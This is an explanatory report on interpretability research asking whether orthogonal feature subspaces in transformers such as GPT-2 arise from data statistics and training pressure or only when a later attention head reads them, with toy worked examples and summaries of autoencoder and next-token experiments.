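# Do orthogonal feature subspaces arise by default in trained networks, or only when something reads them?

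## What the question asks

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these vectors hold and what the network does with it. They still test their methods on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model whose residual stream has 768 entries.

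In "the dog barked", the residual stream at "dog" can hold the current token, "dog", and the previous token, "the", along with much else. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each of these has about 50,000 possible values. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divided the residual stream of GPT-2 Small into parts at right angles to one another. After the fifth layer, one part consistently encoded the current token and another the previous token, while separate parts encoded position in the text and general topic. Their method considers only right-angled divisions, so the result shows that such a division fits the model well but does not measure the angle between the parts.

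The network learned this arrangement while being trained to predict the next token. Researchers disagree about why that training would lead it to represent the current token and the previous token in orthogonal subspaces.

### Five directions in three dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) supplied much of the vocabulary in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. They admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. For example, "the previous token is *the*" and "the previous token is *a*" are separate features.

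Those two features can never hold at the same position. A feature group is a set of features of which at most one is active at a time. Huang and Hahn argue that such groups are pervasive. For example, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob, and if two digits sum to 5, they do not sum to 6. In their ideal case, features in different groups are also independent. The current and previous tokens meet the at-most-one condition exactly but are only roughly independent, since "the" makes "dog" a likely next word and "of" an unlikely one.

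Now shrink the language until it fits on paper. The current token is "cat", "dog" or "hen", the previous token is "the" or "a", and the residual stream has three entries. Huang and Hahn explain their method with a picture of this shape, three features in a plane and two on the remaining axis. One way to fill in the coordinates is:

- cat = (1, 0, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87, 0), hen = (−0.5, −0.87, 0)
- the = (0, 0, 1), a = (0, 0, −1)

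The three animals point in directions 120 degrees apart in the horizontal plane, and the two articles point up and down. For "the dog", the residual stream is dog + the = (−0.5, 0.87, 1). The readout for a feature is the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is 1 for dog and −0.5 for both cat and hen. If the network then sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, the readout is exactly 1 for dog and 0 for cat and hen.

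The example fits five features into three dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, the error that one active feature adds to the readout of another because their directions are not orthogonal (at right angles). In the example, interference occurs only within a group, as when "dog" adds −0.5 to the readout of "cat", and it does little harm because the two never occur together. If they did, the sum cat + dog would be the exact opposite of hen, and each animal would register at half strength. If "the" and "a" occurred together, they would cancel out.

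A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat slice through the origin. The animals span a plane and the articles span a line. These subspaces are orthogonal because every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. We can see why this matters by tilting the line so that "the" becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "a" becomes its opposite, then reading the animals again.

| Text | Articles | Reading for cat | Reading for dog | Reading for hen |
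|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | upright | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| a dog | upright | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| the dog | tilted | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| a dog | tilted | −1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

The animal readings depend on the article when the articles are tilted, but not when they are upright. Even with tilted articles, "dog" has the highest reading both times, so a component that uses only the largest value would still identify the animal correctly.

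Subspace overlap measures the tilt, from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For a line and a plane, one natural measure is the squared length of the shadow that a vector of length 1 on the line casts on the plane. The upright line scores 0, the tilted line scores 0.36, and a line in the plane scores 1. Published measures differ in detail, and some weight directions by how much the data uses them.

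The same problem arises at a larger scale in GPT-2, where 50,000 current tokens and 50,000 previous tokens have to share 768 dimensions with everything else the model represents. Each group must therefore be in superposition. This doesn't require the two groups to occupy orthogonal subspaces, so any orthogonality between them needs a separate explanation.

### What it means for a head to read a subspace

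Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head's QK matrix scores how strongly one position should attend to another. If r is the vector at the attending position and s is the vector at a candidate position, the score is the number rᵀ W_QK s. The softmax function turns the scores for all candidates into shares that add up to 1. The OV matrix then determines what the head copies from the attended positions and in which directions it writes the copy into the residual stream of the attending position.

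Both matrices pass the vector through a smaller space. A head in GPT-2 Small reduces the 768 entries to 64, so on each side of the score at least 704 dimensions have no effect. A head reads a subspace if changes to the vector inside the subspace alter the score or the copy, and changes at right angles to it alter neither. In the toy language, a head whose matrices ignore the third coordinate reads the animals but not the articles. The architecture ensures that every head reads some subspace, but training determines whether that subspace coincides with a feature group and whether other groups overlap it.

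An induction head shows why a model would benefit from representing the current and previous tokens separately. Suppose the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again. An early head has already copied the previous token into each position, so the position of "Lovelace" holds the current token "Lovelace" and the previous token "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head compares the current token with the *previous* token at every earlier position and finds a match at "Lovelace". It then copies the *current* token from there, which raises the model's probability of "Lovelace" as the next word. At the earlier position, the head's QK matrix has to read the previous-token features and its OV matrix has to read the current-token features. If the two groups of features shared directions, the wrong token could affect the attention score or the copied information.

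A reader is any later component that takes information from the activations. This includes attention heads, MLP layers (blocks of neurons that process each position by itself), and the output matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction. The forum post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives an example in which an MLP layer could use both groups at once, computing a feature for the actor Will Smith from "the previous token is *will*" and "the current token is *smith*".

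### Three senses of "by default"

People who say that orthogonal subspaces do or do not arise by default can mean quite different things.

"By default" can mean that the orthogonality is there before training begins, because the space is large. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.036 in 768. *Toward A Mathematical Framework* builds on the fact that even an exponentially large random collection of vectors is, with high probability, almost orthogonal pair by pair. On this basis, the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes published results on how models represent categories and hierarchies, describing the orthogonality they report as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

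A high-dimensional space alone doesn't make groups of features orthogonal. If each of the 50,000 possible current tokens gets a random direction, those directions together span all 768 dimensions, and so do random directions for the previous tokens. Almost every pair of directions is then nearly orthogonal, but the two subspaces are identical, so their overlap is 1. High dimensions can keep groups apart only if something has confined at least one of them to a small part of the space. An attention head in GPT-2 Small does part of this by construction, because it can write to at most 64 dimensions.

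A different claim, the default view, is that the statistics of the data and the generic pressure of training are enough to produce the orthogonality, whatever later reads the information. On this view, training pushes apart the directions of features that occur together, because overlap would damage their readout, and packs mutually exclusive features into shared directions, where they interfere little. Huang and Hahn conclude that, in the ideal case, each feature group can form its own subspace orthogonal to the rest, and they show this happening in a toy network that only compresses and reconstructs its input. *Transformers learn factored representations* claims in its abstract that transformers trained on next-token prediction learn to split their world into parts and represent the parts in orthogonal subspaces.

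The default view holds that orthogonal subspaces form no matter which reader later uses the features, but it allows that there is one. In the toy network, the output layer reads every feature, because it must recover them all. Even then, it isn't obvious that features will divide into orthogonal subspaces. Jermyn (2022) set out to explain this division in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that he had found such a division wasteful, since a network that spreads its features over all dimensions has more freedom to keep each overlap small. He came to think that the answer depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

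Finally, "by default" can mean that training produces the orthogonality because some reader needs it, though not necessarily an attention head. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives such an account. It studies transformers that infer their task from the prompt, using one mode for tasks seen in training and another for unfamiliar ones. The two modes occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. Later layers read one subspace as a set of probabilities over the training tasks. Any other information there would corrupt the predictions, so the training loss pushes it out. The paper offers this explanation tentatively and without a theorem, but it reports that the orthogonality is absent early in training, which counts against the size of the space as the cause in this case. In this account, the pressure comes from the reader of the first subspace, not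 from a reader of the information that is pushed out. By the same logic, a head that reads only the current token could cause training to move information about the previous token into an orthogonal subspace, even if no component ever used that information.

The reader view holds that a feature group gets an orthogonal subspace only because a later attention head uses it. The closest thing to an explicit statement of this view is in a forum exchange under *Toward A Mathematical Framework*. A commenter had proposed an attention head that spots repeated tokens using only two dimensions, whatever the vocabulary size. The tokens would sit at equal steps around a circle, so that each one matches itself best. jake_mendel, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research who was answering for the post, replied that this works because tokens are mutually exclusive, and that it would need a dedicated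 two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Training would have to learn that layout specifically, he wrote, because "these orthogonal subspaces do not happen generically". He and his co-authors saw no good reason to expect such a layout apart from the attention head that uses it, even where the features are mutually exclusive.

That is a claim about missing reasons, and it is weaker than "only because a head uses it". The stronger claim is a hypothesis, useful mainly because it is easy to refute. One feature group in an orthogonal subspace that no head reads now or ever read during training would refute it.

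Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, take a position between the two camps. When they added an attention head to a toy network, the features that the head attends to became orthogonal to all the others. They attribute this effect to a generic pressure, the network's need to reconstruct its input with little interference, and in their model the head determines which features benefit from it. The result therefore only partly supports the reader view. Their features are also individual directions, not mutually exclusive groups.

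*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) defines a semantic subspace as one whose content can fully determine a head's attention scores, and assigns everything else to a space of "non-attended information". That suits the paper's purpose, but using the definition here would make an attention head necessary by definition, so we could no longer test whether it was. We have to define the groups by properties of the input, such as the current token or the one before it, and then search for readers separately.

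### What the answer changes for interpretability

Suppose an analyst finds that a late layer of GPT-2 represents the previous token in a subspace orthogonal to those of other features. If orthogonal subspaces arise by default, this shows only that the model represents the previous token there, since information that no component uses would also have an orthogonal subspace. If they arise only when something reads them, the orthogonality suggests that some attention head uses the previous token, or that one did at an earlier layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a subspace can persist after the last head that reads it.

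A version of this problem arises with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to extract a property from a network's activations. As Franco and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but does not by itself show that the model uses it. If orthogonal subspaces arise by default, finding one without labels, as Huang and Hahn's method does, is no stronger evidence of use, even though no one told the method what to look for. Huang and Hahn also test for use by replacing the content of one subspace with content from a different input and measuring how the model's output changes. This test does not depend on why the subspaces are orthogonal.

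They also plan to treat subspaces as the variables of an algorithm and to use the weights to determine which heads read which variables. On the default view, some of those variables will be unused, so the analyst has to test each one. On the reader view, information that no attention head reads might be spread across the subspaces of other groups, and a method that looks for orthogonal subspaces could miss it even if an MLP layer or the output matrix relies on it.

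## The case from data statistics and limited space

Most of the evidence for the default view comes from a network with no attention heads. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after compressing it into a smaller space. Elhage and colleagues studied one that computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x lists how strongly each feature is present, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so Wx is the sum of the active features' directions, as in a residual stream. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of that sum with every feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each readout, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between the output x′ and the input x, summed over all features.

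### Interference that the ReLU can remove

Let w_i be the direction of feature i, and suppose every direction has length 1. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i

The sum in the middle is the interference. Suppose features i and j belong to the same group and j is on. Then i is off, and its correct output is 0. If w_i · w_j is negative, the interference pushes i's readout below zero and the ReLU clips it to 0. If w_i · w_j is positive but small, a slightly negative bias also brings the output to 0. That bias lowers the readouts of features that are on too, and training compensates by making their vectors a little longer.

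If i and j belong to different groups and both are on, the correct output for i is the positive number x_i, but the readout is x_i + (w_i · w_j) x_j. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it doesn't remove the error. The bias can't correct the error either, because the bias is constant, while the interference generally depends on which member of the other group is on. The reliable way to remove the error is to make w_i · w_j zero.

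A smaller version of the toy language, with two dimensions and four features, puts numbers on this. The current token is "cat" or "dog", the previous token is "the" or "a", every feature that is on has strength 1, and the bias is zero. Consider three layouts:

- Right angles: cat = (1, 0), dog = (−1, 0), the = (0, 1), a = (0, −1)
- Tilted: the animals stay where they are, the = (0.6, 0.8), a = (−0.6, −0.8)
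- Mixed: cat = (1, 0), the = (−1, 0), dog = (0, 1), a = (0, −1)

| Text | Squared error, right angles | Squared error, tilted | Squared error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |
| a cat | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| the dog | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| a dog | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |

With the groups at right angles, "the cat" gives the vector (1, 1). The readouts are 1 for "cat" and "the" and −1 for "dog" and "a", and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. With the articles tilted, the readout for "cat" is 1.6 after "the" and 0.4 after "a". The article's readout is also off by 0.6, so the squared error is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Shortening the directions would reduce this error but not remove it, because the readout for "cat" would still depend on the article. Changing the bias alone wouldn't reduce it, because that would shift 1.6 and 0.4 by the same amount. In general,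 the error is 2s² for an overlap of s, so a slight tilt adds very little error.

The mixed layout uses the same four arrows as the right-angled one, with their labels swapped. "Cat" and "the" cancel out, and so do "dog" and "a". Both texts therefore produce the vector (0, 0), and no decoder could tell them apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of collision for three features at 120 degrees, which sum to zero when all three are equally active.

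The arrows are the same, so the total overlap is the same and only its location differs. This also holds for larger networks. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound from classical geometry. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For 40 features in 12 dimensions, that is about 93. If the network instead gives each of two groups of 20 its own six dimensions, each group's minimum is about 47, and the total is again about 93. Separating the groups therefore moves all the overlap inside them without adding any, and the ReLU can remove much of the resulting interference there.

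### Forty features in twelve dimensions

Huang and Hahn (ICLR 2026) trained this autoencoder on that case. For each input, they left each group off 25% of the time and otherwise switched on one random member, with a strength between 0 and 1. After training, features in different groups always had a dot product of zero, while features in the same group overlapped. The network left 5.9% of the features' variance unexplained. The network consists only of W, b and a ReLU, so no attention head can have caused the separation.

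Some error is unavoidable here because at most 12 directions in six dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, so a group of 20 always has some interference that the ReLU alone can't clip. But 5.9% is probably not the lowest error the network could reach. Huang and Hahn found that each group occupied five dimensions, which would leave two of the twelve dimensions unused. Their otherwise identical runs with groups off 0% or 50% of the time left only 2.8% unexplained. Training may have settled on a poor arrangement, although the groups still separated.

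Their appendix varies the set-up:

| Group sizes | Dimensions | Time each group is off | Variance unexplained | Relation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 0% | 2.8% | orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 5.9% | orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 50% | 2.8% | orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 3.5% | small overlaps |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 16.6% | the two groups of 15 overlap |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 6.6% | orthogonal |
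| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% | orthogonal, with some orthogonality inside groups |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 25% | 2.5% | orthogonal |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 3.3% | orthogonal |

The run in which each group is off 75% of the time supports the derivation. Both groups are on in only about 6% of inputs, compared with 56% when each is off 25% of the time. Interference between groups therefore rarely causes an error, so removing it lowers the loss less. By this reasoning, the current and previous tokens should separate strongly, because both are present at every position except the first.

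In the runs with four groups, a network with 16 dimensions has enough room to make some features orthogonal even within their groups. With 10 dimensions, it can't give every group its own subspace, and the two groups of 15 features share one. Huang and Hahn attribute this to frequency, since each feature in those groups is on in 5% of inputs, compared with 15% for features in the smaller groups. The network that fails has 2.5 dimensions per group, while the largest network has 16 and keeps its groups apart. The number of features per dimension doesn't explain the failure, because the largest network has more than six and the failing one has four.

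Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusiveness may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity, which means that each feature is rarely on. Their experiments don't separate the two, because each feature in a group of 20 mutually exclusive features is on at most 5% of the time. Earlier experiments with features that are sparse but not exclusive help show what exclusiveness adds.

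### Clusters without groups

Elhage and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 400 features in 30 dimensions. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, so the data contained no groups. The network still divided them into small clusters in orthogonal subspaces. Depending on the sparsity, the clusters formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Geometers call such a combination of shapes in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product.

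"Toy Models of Superposition" starts its explanation with inputs that have a single active feature, which matter most when features are very sparse. For these inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, so it adds no error. When several features are active, grouping features into small clusters makes it less likely that many of them interfere at once. The researchers thought there was a good chance that the shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

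Orthogonal subspaces can therefore form without mutually exclusive groups. But when all features are statistically alike, the data don't determine which ones end up in the same cluster. Elhage and colleagues examined this by adding correlated sets, whose features all switch on and off together, and anticorrelated sets, which are feature groups.

In two dimensions, where every direction can be plotted, anticorrelated features tended to interfere with one another, especially negatively. Correlated features tended to be orthogonal, but when there wasn't enough room for that, they pointed in similar directions, because positive interference is less harmful than negative interference when both features are active. With even less room, two correlated features merged into a single direction that represented their sum.

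A larger network with two sets of correlated features showed the same tendency. The network as a whole was in superposition, but the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to one another. Huang and Hahn found the counterpart for mutually exclusive features, which share a subspace because they never occur together. Their experiment also extends the earlier one by giving each group room for several dimensions.

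### When dividing the space lowers the loss

Jermyn considered a network that has to place n features in d dimensions and splits those dimensions into k orthogonal subspaces of equal size. Only features in the same subspace can overlap, so increasing k reduces the number of overlapping pairs, which is about n²/2k. But each subspace has only d/k dimensions, so increasing k also increases the typical overlap ε between features in the same subspace.

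Whether the loss is lower with one undivided space or many subspaces depends on how fast it grows with the overlap between features. Suppose a pair of features with overlap ε adds ε^α to the loss. If α is large, the loss comes mostly from the largest overlaps, which favours one undivided space. If α is small, the number of overlapping pairs matters more, which favours many subspaces.

Jermyn first estimated ε with a simplified form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit into a space. He used this estimate to derive a formula for the best number of subspaces. A reader, Aryan Bhatt, pointed out that Jermyn had reversed the condition on α, and that the formula gave more subspaces as α rose, the opposite of the post's conclusion. The formula locates a maximum of the loss, not a minimum.

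Jermyn traced the problem to a term he had dropped from the lemma. This term makes overlaps grow faster when subspaces are small. With it restored, he could no longer find a solution by hand, so he computed the loss for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. For the values of α up to 2 that he plotted, dividing the space gave the lowest loss, and the best number of subspaces fell as α rose. Slightly above 2, a single space was best. His conclusion therefore still held, although his original derivation was wrong.

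The corrected calculation also doesn't apply to clusters as small as those Elhage and colleagues found. Those had between one and three dimensions, whereas the restored formula requires at least about 180 for each subspace in Jermyn's example. The argument describes a trade-off that could lead to orthogonal subspaces, but it can't predict pairs or triangles.

Nanda, who had thought the division wasteful, worked through a smaller case in the comments. A network could fit 1,000 vectors into 100 dimensions by putting 500 in the first 50 dimensions and 500 in the rest. That makes 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs exactly orthogonal, but vectors within each half overlap more. Nanda still wondered why a network would use a strict partition to get so many orthogonal pairs. Eight arrows spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane, for example, form many right angles but don't divide into orthogonal subspaces.

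Jermyn accepted the example and counted the orthogonal pairs in a different arrangement. If the 1,000 vectors form ten sets of 100, with the vectors in each set orthogonal to one another and the sets at arbitrary angles, there are about 50,000 orthogonal pairs, a fifth as many as in the split into halves. He added that some other arrangement might do better.

Nanda suggested that the number of orthogonal pairs is largest when ten vectors lie along each of 100 perpendicular axes. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, confirms that no arrangement has more. But a network could not tell apart ten features of varying strength on one line, so the loss must depend on more than the number of orthogonal pairs.

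Nanda also suspected that "some kind of conservation property" limits the total interference. Shi and colleagues' lower bound on the total squared overlap is such a property. The bound is 9,000 both for 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions and for two sets of 500 vectors in 50 dimensions each. If the loss adds up squared overlaps (α = 2), dividing the space therefore makes no difference at the optimum. Concentrating the same total in fewer pairs lowers the loss when α is below 2 and raises it when α is above 2.

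*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022) illustrates the balanced case with a different toy network. The network squares each entry of the compressed vector Wx and sums the squares, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the squared features. When the features are independent, the loss penalizes every pair of features in proportion to their squared overlap. The paper proves that any embedding that makes full use of the available dimensions divides into blocks that don't interfere with each other. But a single block containing every feature also satisfies the theorem, and the network always formed one large block.

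Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove a related theorem for the autoencoder. When features use all the available capacity, each lies within a single eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ, a subspace in which the matrix multiplies every vector by the same factor. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, but one eigenspace can fill the whole space, so this theorem doesn't guarantee that features divide into orthogonal subspaces either.

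The case for the default view therefore depends on overlap doing more harm between some pairs of features than others. For example, overlap between "cat" and "the" does much more harm than overlap between "cat" and "dog". Nanda gives a similar explanation. Interference is much more damaging between features that occur together, so he expected the best packing to allow overlap between features that don't, probably in a tegum product. This explains why the space divides and why each subspace holds one feature group.

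### Groups that are not independent

Huang and Hahn made their groups statistically independent, but the words in a text are not independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same autoencoder on real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs.

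The network learned similar directions for words that often appeared together. For example, "December" contributed positively to the readout of "Christmas", and this interference helps the reconstruction when both words are present. The effect was stronger for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network recovered almost nothing from an input containing only one of these words, but it explained more than half of each word's variance in real contexts. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test samples that contained it.

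How much correlated features overlap depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, with neighbours correlated, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle in which neighbours overlapped. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 they were all orthogonal. On the Wikipedia data, words clustered clearly by meaning with 200 dimensions and more weakly with 800.

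The clusters at 800 dimensions became clear again when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To read features separately, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for each. If the features are correlated, it can use shorter directions that reinforce one another. Suppose that in the toy language "the" came only before "cat" and "a" only before "dog". The network could then point "cat" and "the" in one direction and "dog" and "a" in the opposite direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. It would still reconstruct every text exactly, while the total squared length would fall from 4 to 2.

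This qualifies what the default view predicts for language models. When the previous token is "the", the current token is likely to be a noun, so in a tight space, or with enough weight decay, the direction for a previous "the" might tilt towards the directions for nouns. It is unclear how large this tilt would be. The experiment didn't test the pressure to separate groups against the benefit of aligning correlated features, because the words in these inputs don't form exclusive groups, and any number of months can appear in one passage.

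### A reader for every feature

Huang and Hahn put the groups into their data by hand, so their experiment shows how an autoencoder responds to exclusive, independent groups, but not how often text contains them. The current token is an exclusive group by definition, but topics are less clear-cut, since a passage can be about both music and law. The largest of their toy networks also has only about six features per dimension, while the current and previous tokens alone give GPT-2 Small about 130.

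A more fundamental limitation is that the output layer reads every feature. Interference from "the" counts as an error only because the loss compares the readout of "cat" with its true value. The experiment refutes the literal claim that an orthogonal subspace always requires an attention head. But a defender of the reader view can answer that the claim concerns transformers, and that the output layer reads the features here as an attention head would there. Franco and colleagues added an attention head to this autoencoder but kept the reconstruction loss, so every feature still had a reader.

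Removing the reader by giving one group no weight in the loss would make that group disappear from the autoencoder, so nobody could measure its angle to the others. Elhage and colleagues weighted each feature's error by its importance and found that the network doesn't represent features that matter too little. Scherlis and colleagues derived the same result for their network. A transformer, by contrast, can keep information in its residual stream that no later component reads. Its training loss also scores only next-token prediction and doesn't directly reward keeping the previous token recoverable.

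## The case from next-token training

The argument from reconstruction doesn't necessarily apply to next-token prediction. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Adam Shai and colleagues at Simplex, a research group at the Astera Institute, tested whether next-token training also produces orthogonal subspaces. They generated artificial text from several hidden processes running in parallel. They had built the processes, so they knew what an ideal predictor would track and could look for it in the residual stream.

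### Keeping track of a hidden process

Their simplest process, Mess3, is always in one of three hidden states. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the symbol 0, 1 or 2, which matches the new state 60% of the time. Each of the two wrong symbols appears 20% of the time.

An observer sees only the symbols. Before the first one, each state has probability 1/3. After a 0, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and after a second 0 they are about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. These three numbers are the observer's belief state. They contain all the information in past symbols about future ones, so a network that predicts as well as possible needs them or something equivalent. Since they add up to 1, they vary in only two dimensions, and every possible belief state is a point in a triangle. At each corner, the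 observer is certain of the state.

Shai and others had already found this kind of geometry in transformers trained on a single process. The new experiment tests transformers trained on several processes at once.

### One large space or several small ones

Suppose a text has a hidden topic, sport or law, and a hidden tone, formal or casual. Given the evidence so far, sport is 80% likely and a formal tone is 60% likely. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination: 0.48 for formal sport, 0.32 for casual sport, 0.12 for formal law and 0.08 for casual law. These four numbers add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation stores one number for the topic and one for the tone, each in its own direction.

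If topic and tone are independent given the text so far, the factored representation loses nothing, because multiplying its numbers gives back all four probabilities. If they are correlated, it does lose something:

| Case | Formal sport | Casual sport | Formal law | Casual law | Sport overall | Formal overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
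| Correlated | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The factored representation keeps only the last two columns, which are the same in both cases, even though a formal text is certainly about sport in the second case.

The factored representation uses fewer dimensions than the joint one, and the difference grows quickly with the number of processes, or factors. If the belief about factor n has d_n entries, the joint representation needs d_1 × d_2 × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, while the factored one needs (d_1 − 1) + (d_2 − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). For five factors with three states each, the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. For ten such factors, the counts are 59,048 and 20.

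The factored representation remains lossless only if new tokens don't create correlations between the factors. Shai and colleagues call factors conditionally independent if, after seeing the next token, an observer can update the belief about each factor separately. In symbols, the update for token x is a matrix T(x), and the condition is

T(x) = T_1(x) ⊗ T_2(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

where ⊗ combines the separate updates into one update of the joint probabilities. If the beliefs start out independent, this update leaves them independent. The factors can still influence one another, provided the tokens reveal the influence. For example, the tone may depend on which topic word the text has just used, because the observer sees that word.

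This argument gives the number of dimensions but not the angles between the planes. The ten numbers for five factors could be recovered just as well if the five planes were tilted towards one another, as long as they still spanned ten dimensions together. Shai and colleagues therefore include orthogonality in their hypothesis about what transformers learn. They also predict that training will favour the factored form even when there is room for the joint one, and even when factoring loses information.

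### Five processes and 433 tokens

Three of the five processes in the experiment were copies of Mess3. The other two were copies of Bloch Walk, which a single quantum bit can generate but no finite set of hidden states can. The observer's knowledge of a Bloch Walk process also varies in two dimensions, and the process emits one of four symbols.

At each step, the five symbols combine into a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start marker brings the vocabulary to 433. For instance, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3, 0 become token 92, and changing the first symbol to 0 gives token 90. The transformer receives only the token numbers, so nothing in its input indicates that tokens 92 and 90 share four symbols.

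The main model was a small relative of GPT-2 with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. The researchers trained it on sequences of eight tokens, without weight decay. They then counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream activations after the last layer. Before training, the count was about 100. It fell below ten early in training and then levelled off at 11.

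The factored prediction is 10. The joint prediction by the same measure is 135, because many of its 242 dimensions carry little variance. The main model's residual stream has 120 dimensions, too few for either 135 or 242, so that model alone can't show that training favours the factored form. A wider transformer with 480 dimensions could easily have fitted the joint representation, but it still learned the factored one. The result also held for sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

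Linear regression on the activations recovered the belief about each of the five processes. The regression would also have worked with a joint representation, since the probability of sport is the sum of the probabilities of formal and casual sport. The evidence against the joint representation comes from the dimension count.

To measure the angles, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed. They took the directions in which the activations varied most as a candidate subspace for that process. They then measured the overlap between these subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. For a line and a plane, this is the squared length of the shadow described earlier.

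The subspaces overlapped substantially before training, so the size of the space alone does not explain the later drop in overlap. During training, it fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only between one factor's two strongest directions and the other's. These directions carry most of the information about the process.

The researchers also counted dimensions for each factor separately. The counts added up to 14, while the data for all factors together needed 12. They read the gap as a sign that the subspaces are only approximately orthogonal. But dimension counts are a weak test of angles, because two lines 60 degrees apart need one dimension each and two together, just like perpendicular lines. Perfectly orthogonal subspaces can also need fewer dimensions together than separately, because the 95% threshold applies to their total variance when they are counted together. The overlap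 measure is better evidence. The total of 14 probably consists of two dimensions for each Mess3 process and four for each Bloch Walk, which is twice the number predicted for a Bloch Walk.

### Structure in the token embedding

The token embedding table gives each token the vector that enters the first layer. The architecture does not tie one token's vector to another's, but after training the vectors occupied only about 12 dimensions. This is the number expected if each vector is a sum of five parts, one per symbol. Three of the parts have three possible symbols, which form a triangle and take two dimensions. The other two have four, which form a tetrahedron and take three dimensions, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

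The directions of greatest variance in the embedding separated the tokens by symbol, and different directions tracked different processes. If the subspaces had been far from orthogonal, these directions would have tended to mix the processes. The untrained embedding had no such structure.

This part of the experiment is the most similar to the case of the current and previous tokens in GPT-2. Every token contains exactly one of the three symbols of a Mess3 process, so the symbols form a feature group, and the embedding arranges them much like "cat", "dog" and "hen" in the toy language. No attention head has written anything at this point, but all the later layers can read the embedding, and Shai and colleagues suggest that these layers use the factored subspaces throughout.

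### When factoring loses information

Real text doesn't come from independent processes, so in a second experiment the five processes formed a chain in which the symbols of earlier processes changed the rules of later ones. Because the tokens reveal those symbols, the factors remained conditionally independent. The activations settled at 10 dimensions, again as predicted.

A third experiment broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty creates correlations between the factors. Suppose a genuine token would raise the probabilities of "sport" and "formal" from 0.5 to 0.9 each, while a random token would leave them unchanged. If the token has an even chance of being genuine, each probability becomes 0.7. The probability of both together is then 0.53, but a factored representation would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

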